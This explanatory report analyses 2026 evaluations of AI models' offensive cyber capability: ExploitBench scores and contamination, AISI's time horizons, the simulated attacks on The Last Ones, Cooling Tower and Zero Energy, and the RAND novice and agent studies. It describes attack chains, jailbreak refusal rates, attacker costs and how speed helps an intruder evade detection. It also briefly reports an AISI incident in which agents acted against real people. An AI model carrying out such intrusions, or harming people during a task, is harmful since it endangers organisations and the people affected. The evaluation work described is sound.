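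She would not necessarily face a complete attack within hours, however, because the test runs V8 by itself, and a successful exploit would still have to break out of the browser's outer sandbox. Lee and Brumley add that they don't grade whether an exploit works reliably when the software version is uncertain, evades detection or keeps its access afterwards, and they warn against reading the scores as a rate of real attacks. Two government bodies, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, nonetheless used the benchmark to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

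### The scores of autumn 2026 and the problem of contamination

ExploitBench lasted less than four months as a hard test. Lee and Brumley published it in mid-May, and on 1 September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces the company's results for that model and its predecessor, which OpenAI measured without the safeguards on the public product:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
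|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI's set of newer V8 flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering, first attempt) | 55.9% | 88.0% |

OpenAI built the set of newer flaws because it was worried about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test tasks or their solutions. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and so are articles that explain how to exploit them. The new set contains 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, so Astra's training data were much less likely to include information about them.

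Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%. Astra may have memorised some answers for the older flaws, but the newer flaws may also be harder. Epoch AI describes the original 41 flaws as known or strongly suspected to allow code execution. OpenAI describes its 20 newer flaws only as high-severity, and some may be impossible to exploit in this way. In either case, 39% is the better guide to how Astra would perform on a new V8 flaw. That score is more than three times GPT-5.6 Sol's on the same flaws, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of the progress between the two models. However, the sample is small, and OpenAI tested its own product.

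Earlier checks had found little sign of contamination. Wang and colleagues compared four models' CyberGym scores on flaws that became public before and after each model's training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1's score dropped from 9.7% to 5.6%, but the sample included only 142 newer flaws, so the difference could be due to chance. A check this small would miss a moderate effect, and it doesn't cover models trained after the benchmark itself became public.

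ExploitBench has a different protection against memorisation. Its grader changes the memory layout between rounds, so a model that copies a memory address from a published article fails. Hundreds of submissions contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit. But a model can still remember a technique, as a human expert would, and Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

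Scores from separate announcements are hard to compare even when the benchmark has the same name. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a score of 39.5% on ExploitGym for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI released in June. That is well above GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the September table. The specialised training may explain the gap, but so may a longer time limit or different instructions.

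AISI could have provided an independent check, but it had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in which its agents acted against real people. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluations. The testing firm Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol both on narrow tasks and on current commercial products with no planted flaw.

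### Epoch AI's combined index

With so many tests, a model can look extraordinary or ordinary depending on which one is cited. In June 2026 Epoch AI tried to address this by combining about fifteen tests into a single index. Most of them measure how well a model builds exploits, and only one concerns defence.

Epoch first adjusted some scores for tasks that nobody could solve. About 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, so Epoch treated 95% as full marks. For ExploitGym it used 65%, because the benchmark's paper estimates that 60% to 70% of the flaws could lead to code execution with mitigations off. Mythos Preview's 157 exploits therefore counted as 27% rather than 17%.

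Epoch then had to put all the models on one scale. An index of this type estimates a difficulty for each test and a capability for each model, using the values that best reproduce the known scores. It can compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models' scores link those tests. Few models had taken every test, so a plain average would have overrated any that took only easy ones.

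The last step was to draw a straight line through the index values since early 2025 and see how far each new model lay above it. Mythos Preview reached its value about seven months before the line would have (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

Mythos Preview was very probably ahead of the trend, but the intervals are wide enough to fit anything from a modest lead to a year's progress at once. Epoch says that much of the improvement came from large gains on four sets of tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench, which tests theft from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Anthropic created SCONE-Bench and took part in the ExploitGym runs, so the result is not wholly independent of the company. The estimate does not depend on the guess about unsolvable ExploitGym tasks,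 since Epoch got similar results with any ceiling of 50% or more.

### How correct figures led to opposite conclusions

In spring 2026, some people said that Mythos Preview was far ahead of every rival and others said that GPT-5.5 had already caught up, and both groups could cite accurate numbers.

Part of the trouble was that there were two versions of Mythos Preview. AISI first tested an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through the model's development. The news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 performed on par with Mythos in AISI's tests and slightly better on expert puzzles, which was true of the early checkpoint. Project Glasswing's partners had received a stronger version. When AISI tested that version, it took over the simulated company network The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while the early checkpoint and GPT-5.5 had each succeeded in three. It was also the first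 model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower.

With so few attempts, the difference between six successes and three could be luck. But the Cooling Tower result and Epoch's index also show an improvement, so the later version probably was better. The 73% score on expert puzzles, which people still quote as the Mythos Preview score, also came from the early checkpoint.

The other cause was saturation. A test is saturated when the best models are so close to the highest achievable score that their results no longer show which is better. This can happen well below 100%. If ten questions in an exam of a hundred are faulty, a good student and a brilliant one may both score 90. CyberGym had reached about this point by June, when Neowin reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Epoch suspected that the remaining failures were largely due to the benchmark's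 instructions, which did not make clear that only the described flaw counted. When any flaw counted, frontier models could crash the programs at least 95% of the time.

Cal Newport called Mythos Preview's gain incremental based on CyberGym, where it beat Opus 4.6 by 16.5 percentage points. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 built 15 exploits and Mythos Preview built 157. Taken alone, the CyberGym result could reasonably be read as steady progress and the ExploitGym result as an abrupt change. ExploitGym is the better test of the difference between the models because scores on it were still well below the maximum. It is also closer to what Anthropic had claimed, since it requires exploits and not just crashes.

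Benchmark designers have responded with harder tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find a flaw, trigger it and write a patch, using 920 real vulnerabilities. New tests make it possible to tell models apart again, but they make it harder to trace progress over several years unless someone also runs the old models on them.

### The length of task a model can complete

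AISI also uses a measure called the time horizon, because a percentage does not show how hard the tasks would be for a person. The time horizon expresses difficulty as the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI timed experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. AISI then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate how long a task it could complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes of expert work.

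AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in this exercise and uses a simple scaffold. Both choices understate what models can do, but they keep the results comparable across models.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the slower rate, a time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes in a year; at the faster rate, it would grow to about an hour and a half. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI does not know whether they began a faster trend or were a single jump.

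These tasks are hardly long enough to show where the newest models start to fail. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Without failures, there is no way to find the task length at which a model would start to fail, so this measure is saturated too, and its estimates for the newest models have very wide margins of error.

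The estimate for earlier models, a doubling time of 4.7 months, is more robust. Leaving out any single model shifts it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for the time horizons that the research non-profit METR measures on a separate set of software engineering tasks.

People who treat the tests as early warning point out that easy tasks cannot explain such growth, because the set of tasks is fixed. But contamination can still favour newer models, because more of the test material was public when they were trained. A growth rate also does not show how much skill an attacker needs to endanger a defended company. A model could double its time horizon several times and still be caught on its first day inside a well-run network.

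Fixed tasks also show how long defenders have before a given level of skill becomes freely available. In July AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated networks, its performance was closer to that of a model almost seven months older. In 2025 open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Opus 4.6 about $15. AISI cautions that the narrower gap does not indicate how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

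## Simulated networks with no defenders

AISI's simulated networks test whether a model can combine many skills when each step of an attack depends on earlier ones, which its puzzles don't test. The best known is The Last Ones, which imitates a small company's network. AISI thanks SpecterOps, the firm that also worked on Zero Energy, for its expertise in designing and building the ranges used in AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

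### How The Last Ones works

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, which are separate sections of one network. As NIST explains, each run starts with the model already having access to the network, so it does not have to break in from the internet. In the security manager's firm, this would be like the criminals already being connected to the office network. The test therefore does not measure how often an attacker would get that far.

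From there, the route to full control has 32 steps, which AISI groups under nine milestones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the first milestone as initial reconnaissance and the ninth as full network takeover. In between, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model attacks a web application, steals login details, moves from machine to machine and reverse-engineers software. It then has to exploit a command-and-control system, a server from which an operator directs programs on other machines. Later it compromises the system the company uses to build and release its software, and finally copies data out of the network.

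Later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that completes 16 of the 32 has probably done less than half the work. The steps must mostly be completed in order, so the test can't show whether a model that gets stuck at step 12 could complete step 25.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack. This measure of difficulty for a person does not predict how long a model will take or which steps will be hard for it.

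AISI's *More compute, more capability* allows a rough check on the estimate. On puzzles and software engineering tasks, AISI found that an agent typically needs millions of tokens for work that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions for work that takes a week. No model in AISI's tests finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. That threshold falls between the two, as expected for a task of about 20 hours, but individual tasks vary so much that an estimate of 10 or 40 hours would also fit.

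AISI allows 100 million tokens per run. If it had stopped every run at 10 million, a common limit in its earlier tests, it would have recorded no takeovers, even in the spring of 2026. Even 100 million may be too few, since Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit and AISI expects that it would have gone further with more. But each further gain takes more tokens than the last. On its puzzles, AISI found that every doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so going from 50 to 100 million tokens would help about as much as going from 5 to 10 million.

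### Results from April to July 2026

The table gives the published results for runs of up to 100 million tokens. The last column, calculated from the number of takeovers, shows the range of true success rates compatible with each result.

| Model | Reported | Average steps (of 32) | Full takeovers | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
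| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | – | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |

In its failed runs, the early version of Mythos Preview got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 typically did. It completed about 220 steps over ten runs, and its three takeovers account for 96 of them, which leaves an average of about 18 steps for each of the seven failures. The same calculation gives an average of about 15 steps for each of Kimi K3's nine failures.

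One explanation is that the attack has an obstacle somewhere in the middle, and a model that gets past it can often finish. The averages do not prove this, since some failed attempts may have ended very early and others close to the finish. AISI also warns that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long operation organised. A better scaffold might fix the second problem, and a scaffold is easier to improve than the model.

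By August, NIST had reported that four publicly released closed-weight models (models whose developers keep the files private) had finished the range. The most capable models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, and the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. At least for networks without defenders, these results have largely outdated SpecterOps's claim, which it still uses to advertise its ranges, that current models struggle with long-term reasoning and complex chains of attack.

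The open-weight models had more mixed results. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking at the time. But a full run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $85 for Opus 4.6. Someone attacking many weak networks could buy about seventy DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would be useful only if the model sometimes succeeded rather than always stalling at the same step.

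### What ten runs can show

Ten attempts are enough to prove that a model can do something but far too few to establish how often it succeeds. Three successes in ten are compatible with any true success rate between about 7% and 65%, the exact 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were below 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in fewer than one in forty sets of ten runs. If it were above 65%, three or fewer successes would be equally rare.

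The intervals for three and six successes overlap between 26% and 65%, so both versions of Mythos Preview might have the same true success rate. Comparing the two results directly is more informative than checking for overlap. Suppose someone marks nine of twenty cards as successes and the rest as failures, shuffles them and deals them into two piles of ten. The piles will differ by three or more successes in about 37% of deals. Chance alone can therefore often produce a difference as large as the doubling of the success rate between April and May.

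Evaluators would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At that price, a full run would cost about $425 and 42 runs about $18,000. A government institute can afford that, though it would also have to set up and supervise the extra runs.

The evidence that Mythos Preview beat earlier models is much stronger. Before or alongside its April test, AISI gave six other models a total of 40 runs at the full budget, ten each for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and five each for four others. None of those runs finished. If all 50 runs had been equally likely to succeed, all three takeovers would have come from Mythos Preview's ten runs only about 0.6% of the time. The takeovers are weaker evidence that it beat Opus 4.6 in particular, because three successes shared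 at random between two sets of ten runs would all go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. Mythos Preview also averaged 22 steps to Opus 4.6's 16, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the averages do not show how much the runs varied.

An attacker would have less reason than a scientist to care about this uncertainty. At $425 a run and a 30% success rate, each takeover costs about $1,400. If the true rate were 7%, it would cost about $6,100, and if it were 65%, about $650. These are all small sums for a criminal group that expects a large ransom, provided that it could use the model without safeguards, its first failures did not alert anyone, and the target resembled the test network.

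The intervals in the table cover only the chance variation between repeated attempts at The Last Ones, and more runs would not show how a model would do on other networks. A model that happened to be good at the particular techniques this network requires could succeed every time and still fail on the next one. Estimating how a model would do on small company networks in general would take many different networks. AISI had only two such ranges in May, so it did not use them to calculate time horizons. It also treats comparisons based on its ranges as weaker evidence than those based on its larger set of puzzles.

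### Cooling Tower and industrial systems

AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, concerns operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Such attacks often begin on ordinary office computers and move to the machines that control the plant, and Cooling Tower includes both.

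Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so AISI cautioned against concluding that language models could not yet handle industrial equipment.

The newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts in May, which is direct evidence that a model can carry out the industrial steps too, at least in a simulation. It is also some evidence against what Bruce Schneier and David Lie suspected in April, that Mythos Preview would do worse on industrial controls unless the attacker supplied expertise.

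Three of the ten runs succeeded, so the model's success rate on the industrial steps alone could be anywhere from 30%, if every run got past the IT sections, to 100%, if only three did. A rate of 100% would be more worrying for a plant operator, because the office network would then be the main obstacle between an attacker and the machinery. A breakdown of the results by section could show the actual rate.

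Even a perfect score would leave much unknown about attacks on real plants. One simulated system cannot represent the variety of equipment in use, some of it decades old. Causing physical damage may also require knowing the industrial process, such as which valve matters and which mechanical safety device will trip if someone opens it.

### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges have no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for setting off alerts. NIST adds that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path.

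Each of these makes the agent's task easier. Without defensive tooling, it can download and run a well-known hacking program that endpoint protection might have blocked. Without defenders, it can try hundreds of passwords, scan every machine it can reach and return to the same server after twenty failures. In the security manager's firm, an analyst might have disconnected it after the first scan. And because the planted path guarantees that a route exists, an agent that has run out of ideas always has good reason to keep searching.

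The practitioners' objection is therefore well founded for these tests. Ciaran Martin compared the AISI result to a goal against the world's worst goalkeeper, and AISI had itself acknowledged the limitation he was describing. The objection would be even stronger if the models had proved incapable of stealth, but tests on an undefended range cannot show that. Nobody told the models to avoid detection, and they had nothing to gain by it, so the noise they made is a poor guide to how they would behave on a defended network.

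This also limits what evaluators could conclude from alert counts on such a range. Suppose a model set off 200 alerts while taking over a simulated network. A competent security team would probably have noticed at least one, so the same attack would probably fail at a firm with such a team. But if the instructions said that detection would end the run, the model might set off only five alerts, and an overworked team might miss them all. To find out which outcome is more likely, evaluators would have to change the instructions and add someone who responds to alerts.

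*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which is associated with the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reports that on a different set of ranges, current agents "leave warning signals under defensive pressure". They also missed hidden points of attack, struggled with long chains of actions after a first break-in, and varied greatly from one run to the next. However, they did get past defences on individual machines by altering their payloads, the code they deliver to a target. A security team could therefore have noticed the attack, but a firm that relied only on software to block it might not have stopped it.

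Outsiders have sometimes reported AISI's caution as a finding. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* opened by saying that the institute had found the model unable to "reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI had not yet run a test on a hardened network and had left the question open, and the article quotes its caveat further down. A manager who read only the opening would have been reassured by a claim that nobody had evidence for. By December, newer models had taken over a range with security controls, although that range had no security team either.

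### RAND's studies of novices and agents

The AISI ranges test what a model can do alone when specialists set it up, not whether it would turn an unskilled person into a capable attacker. RAND has published two studies in 2026 that bear on the second question. Their results were very different, partly because only the first study included novices.

AISI commissioned that first study. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. Some participants were novices and others had technical experience, including a few kinds of security background. They attempted three complete attack chains that involved network operations, exploiting operating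 systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, and most of the measured benefits of AI were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

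The result was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could have missed a real benefit. If about 80 participants were novices, split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates could have been as large as 22 points either way, so a real benefit of 18 points could easily have gone undetected. The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the models gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue. Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of those with access to AI met refusals, and 40% of those who met refusals needed three or more follow-up requests.

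In the second study, published in June, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rather than to new participants. Running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had eight hours, and almost none completed the hard challenges. The researchers say they used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

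RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is plausible because the prompts required no expertise, but it is an inference, since no novice tried. A beginner might give up when a process hangs, or fail to notice that it has. The models in RAND's comparison were also both newer and able to run commands themselves as agents, whereas participants in the earlier trial had used chatbots and had to carry out the advice. RAND's results are not enough to determine how much each change contributed. If the move from chatbot to agent mattered most, earlier trials of chatbots, including RAND's own, understated what novices could have done with the models available at the time.

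The researchers go further and call it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". This is a fairly small extrapolation from puzzles to real systems, because an unpatched machine has a known flaw that attackers can often look up. But RAND did not attack any such systems, and a company may have other protections around an unpatched machine.

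RAND wants evaluations to include active defenders, and points out that tests of offence alone don't measure how much AI helps the defence. It adds that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that beats a junior analyst might lose to an experienced team, so a success rate would mean little without a description of the defenders.

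### AISI's conclusion

AISI's claim in April was narrower than much of the coverage. It said that finishing The Last Ones showed that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems, once someone had gained access to the network. The words "at least" matter because AISI had run no harder test that could have shown the limits of this ability. The security manager's network is larger than 20 machines and has people watching it, so the finding does not directly apply to her firm, though it may well apply to a small supplier whose systems connect to hers.

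In July AISI and its American counterpart reached almost the same conclusion about Kimi K3, based on its single takeover. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the attack, and its developer, Moonshot AI, had announced that it would publish the model's files within days. AISI had first seen this ability in April, in a model that Anthropic had kept from the public. About three months later, it had appeared in a model that anyone would soon be able to download, though the newer model succeeded less often.

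## Simulated networks with security controls

When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it acknowledged gaps in its ranges and planned to simulate hardened and defended networks with endpoint detection and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. More than a year earlier, in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) had listed poor representation of defensive monitoring as a weakness of hacking puzzles and described AISI's work on ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tooling.

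Zero Energy, which AISI made public on 1 December, completes the half of the April plan that called for hardened networks. Its security controls work automatically, which makes it the most direct test so far of the complaint that agents succeed only because evaluators give them easy networks. Nobody responds to the alerts, so it does not address the separate complaint that evaluators leave out defenders.

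### How AISI built the range

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It runs on Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to manage their users, machines and permissions. Servers called domain controllers hold the accounts for a group of machines, called a domain, and check every login. Anyone with full administrative rights over a domain can control all the Windows machines in it.

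Help Net Security reports that AISI gave the fictional company three separate Active Directory forests, one each for corporate use, management, and research and development. A forest is the largest unit in Active Directory, and administrators of one forest have no rights in another unless someone grants them, so an intruder who takes over the corporate forest still has to find a way into the research forest, where the models' target was.

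Each of the other controls blocks a common shortcut for attackers. A dedicated workstation for administrators keeps their credentials off the laptops used for email, where an intruder could find them. Signing internal traffic lets a server reject messages that someone has altered or relayed from another machine, and encrypting it stops eavesdroppers from reading it. Single sign-on reduces the number of passwords staff have to manage. The range also ran automated endpoint protection.

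The designers of Zero Energy tried to leave no route to full control, unlike those of The Last Ones, who had planted one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as "threat-modelled", meaning that its designers worked out how an attacker might proceed and chose defences accordingly. The NCSC helped to review the security architecture. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, relying on another outlet's summary, that the reviewers found no complete route to the target.

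AISI therefore could not be sure beforehand that the test had a solution. This removes much of the help that a planted route gives, though perhaps not all of it. AISI gave the models only an objective, and a model that recognises a test may guess that the evaluators would not set an impossible task.

### What the models did

Each run began on a virtual machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that internet access was off throughout. Without it, the models could not look up documentation, download another tool or search for a published exploit, all of which a real attacker could do.

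According to AISI, the two Astra models treated the attack as research, forming hypotheses about how the hardened services worked and designing experiments to test them. They combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired tools when they lacked a suitable one. The work drew on cryptography, operating system internals and the analysis of protocols (the rules machines follow to exchange messages).

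AISI said that none of its earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour. The difference may be partly due to the test, because a range with a planted route mostly rewards a model for recognising weaknesses that the designers put there. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the same network, so a suitable test was not enough to produce the behaviour.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost | 95% exact interval |
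|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 | 72–100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests a true success rate of about 74% or more. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval for its success rate to 62%. Both models' true success rates on this network were therefore very probably above 50%.

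Several headlines gave the completion time as five hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took "just over five hours", but that was its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and used 73.1 million tokens.

The cost of a takeover had also fallen sharply since the spring. At an estimated $425 a run, each successful Mythos Preview takeover of The Last Ones would have cost about $700 to $1,400, depending on the version. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a better-protected network for $168. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the Mythos Preview estimate relies on a press report of the model's price.

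AISI's evaluation of Zero Energy covered only the three OpenAI models, so it doesn't show how Mythos Preview would have done. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the results show the Astra models are "far more capable" than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. They may be, but the direct evidence of progress comes from comparing them with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Time as a defence

GPT-6.2 Astra was no more successful than GPT-6 Astra in completed runs, but it took little more than a third of the time. On a range without defenders, this speed affects only the cost of the test, but a company's security team would have less time to react to a faster intruder.

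If an agent started work inside the security manager's network at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it would finish at about half past twelve on Sunday at GPT-6 Astra's median speed, and before half past nine on Saturday morning at GPT-6.2 Astra's. If her SOC has nobody on duty at night, the faster attack could be over before an analyst opens the first alert.

Speed could help an attacker avoid being caught. If the security team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping the intruder, an attack of 42.6 hours would escape about 1% of the time, one of 15.4 hours about 20%, and one as short as the fastest run about 57%. These percentages depend entirely on the assumed 10%. They also assume that a faster attack produces no more suspicious activity per hour than a slow one. If the chance of detection depends on the number of suspicious actions rather than on time, an agent that does the same things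 faster gains much less.

Several agents can also work at the same time. According to Diario TI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The twelve runs add up to more than 120 hours, even if every run below the median was as short as the fastest one. Four days have only 96 hours, so AISI must have run some of them simultaneously. A criminal group with enough money and access to such a model could likewise attack several companies at once, whereas human hackers would need more people to do so.

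### Which caveats make the result less alarming

The most important caveat is that the test had no security team, which made the models' task easier, as it had on AISI's earlier ranges. This may have helped them even more here, because they relied heavily on trial and error, and each failed attempt on a monitored network is another chance for someone to notice. The test results don't show how many failed attempts the models needed or how easily a trained observer would have spotted them.

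AISI had also intended the models to break into outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services and domain controllers directly. AISI says this put the models in a position of "assumed compromise", though they still had no login.

This error removed most of the initial-access stage and weakened the segmentation that should have kept an outsider away from the most sensitive servers. The result is therefore poor evidence that the models could get past a well-configured boundary, but better evidence about what happens once an intruder has a foothold. Professional penetration testers often start from inside because they expect somebody to open a bad attachment eventually. An intruder who came in through a clerk's laptop would usually have the clerk's account too,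 and so more access than the Astra models had.

The mistake also shows that a reviewed design does not guarantee a secure network. The NCSC helped to review the architecture, but AISI had to configure the simulated network to match it. Diario TI reports that AISI's own checks missed the error. Companies make similar mistakes, and an attacker needs to find only one. In that respect the error made Zero Energy more realistic, although it also changed the test AISI had planned.

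AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard. This feature keeps certain login secrets in an isolated part of a machine's memory, so that even an intruder who controls the operating system cannot simply read them. Switching it off can only have helped the attacker. Credential Guard makes it harder to steal secrets from workstations and ordinary servers, but it does not protect the account database on a domain controller, where the target hash was stored. If the models reached that database without stealing secrets from another machine's memory, the feature would have made little difference.

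The software was also slightly old, with no patches from September 2026 or later. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the range lacked about two months of fixes that a company that patches within hours would have installed. Zero Energy was no more out of date than a company that takes a quarter to install updates. The missing patches also favoured the attacker, but probably by less than they would outside a laboratory, because the model had no internet access. It could not read about flaws that became public after its training ended and would have had to find them itself.

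The objective was narrower than that of most real attacks. An intruder with the administrator's hash can control the research domain, but a thief would still have to find the valuable files and copy them out, and an extortionist would have to encrypt the machines and deal with the backups. These steps take time and create more alerts. But some attackers need much less than control of a domain. A spy who wants one set of designs may need only one badly protected file server.

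AISI ran the models without their safeguards, so the result is less alarming for anyone worried about the public misusing the released product. OpenAI says that on its own jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. The share of attempted attacks that would succeed could be higher or lower than the 8.5% of requests that got through. An attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, but an attack lasting many hours needs the model to comply at every stage. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk.

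### Which caveats point the other way

Zero Energy was small, new and entirely on the company's own premises. It had no real users and none of the clutter that builds up in an organisation over the years. Several of these omissions made the models' task harder, although they are sometimes listed with the others as reasons for doubt. Unlike the security manager's organisation in the first example, Zero Energy had nobody who might answer a phishing message or leave a password in a shared folder, and no forgotten server left over from a merger for an intruder to hide on.

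The effect of network size is less clear. An agent can examine every machine on a small network, but may waste days searching the wrong part of a large one. Large networks also have more administrators, more exceptions to the rules and more old equipment, which give a patient attacker more chances. A test on one small network cannot show which effect is stronger.

The effect that cloud services would have had is even harder to judge. AISI notes that a network with no cloud component is now uncommon, because companies usually depend on outside providers for logins, security software and other services. A cloud provider may apply patches faster than the customer would and check each login for signs of stolen credentials. But cloud services also add new kinds of account, new permissions that can be misconfigured and a login page that anyone on the internet can reach. Zero Energy gives no evidence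 of whether the Astra models would be as good at attacking such systems as they were at attacking local Windows servers, or much worse.

None of these conditions easily explains why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. If the router error and missing patches had made the range trivial, Sol should have been able to solve it too. The caveats therefore weaken the result as evidence of the danger to a given company much more than as evidence of the speed of progress.

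### Why AISI calls the result a floor

AISI calls its findings "a conservative estimate" of the two models' capabilities. It says the models might do better with a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide, and it cites their new research behaviour as another reason to think they can do more than it has shown. That behaviour is suggestive but not strong evidence, because evaluators can infer from it that their earlier tests missed something, but not how much is still missing.

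The perfect score is a better reason, because a model that succeeds in every run has not reached the limit of its ability. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer, and now has no harder published range on which the Astra models fail. It told reporters that Zero Energy had taken five months to design, build and secure, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

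The December result shows the minimum GPT-6.2 Astra can do in a test when nobody intervenes. That minimum would stand even if AISI added a security team and the model then succeeded in only two of twelve runs. The router error is a bigger problem for AISI's claim. If the institute fixed it and both models then failed from outside, AISI would have to limit its finding to attackers who can already reach the internal servers.

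AISI plans to check this in the next version, which it says will have stronger isolation between parts of the network and two starting positions, one outside and one inside. It also intends to test models from other companies. Diario TI notes that OpenAI had already placed both Astra models at the Critical level of its own cyber scale and did not comment on AISI's results. OpenAI's alarming assessment was followed by a test from a government body with no product to sell, which makes the alarm harder to dismiss as marketing.

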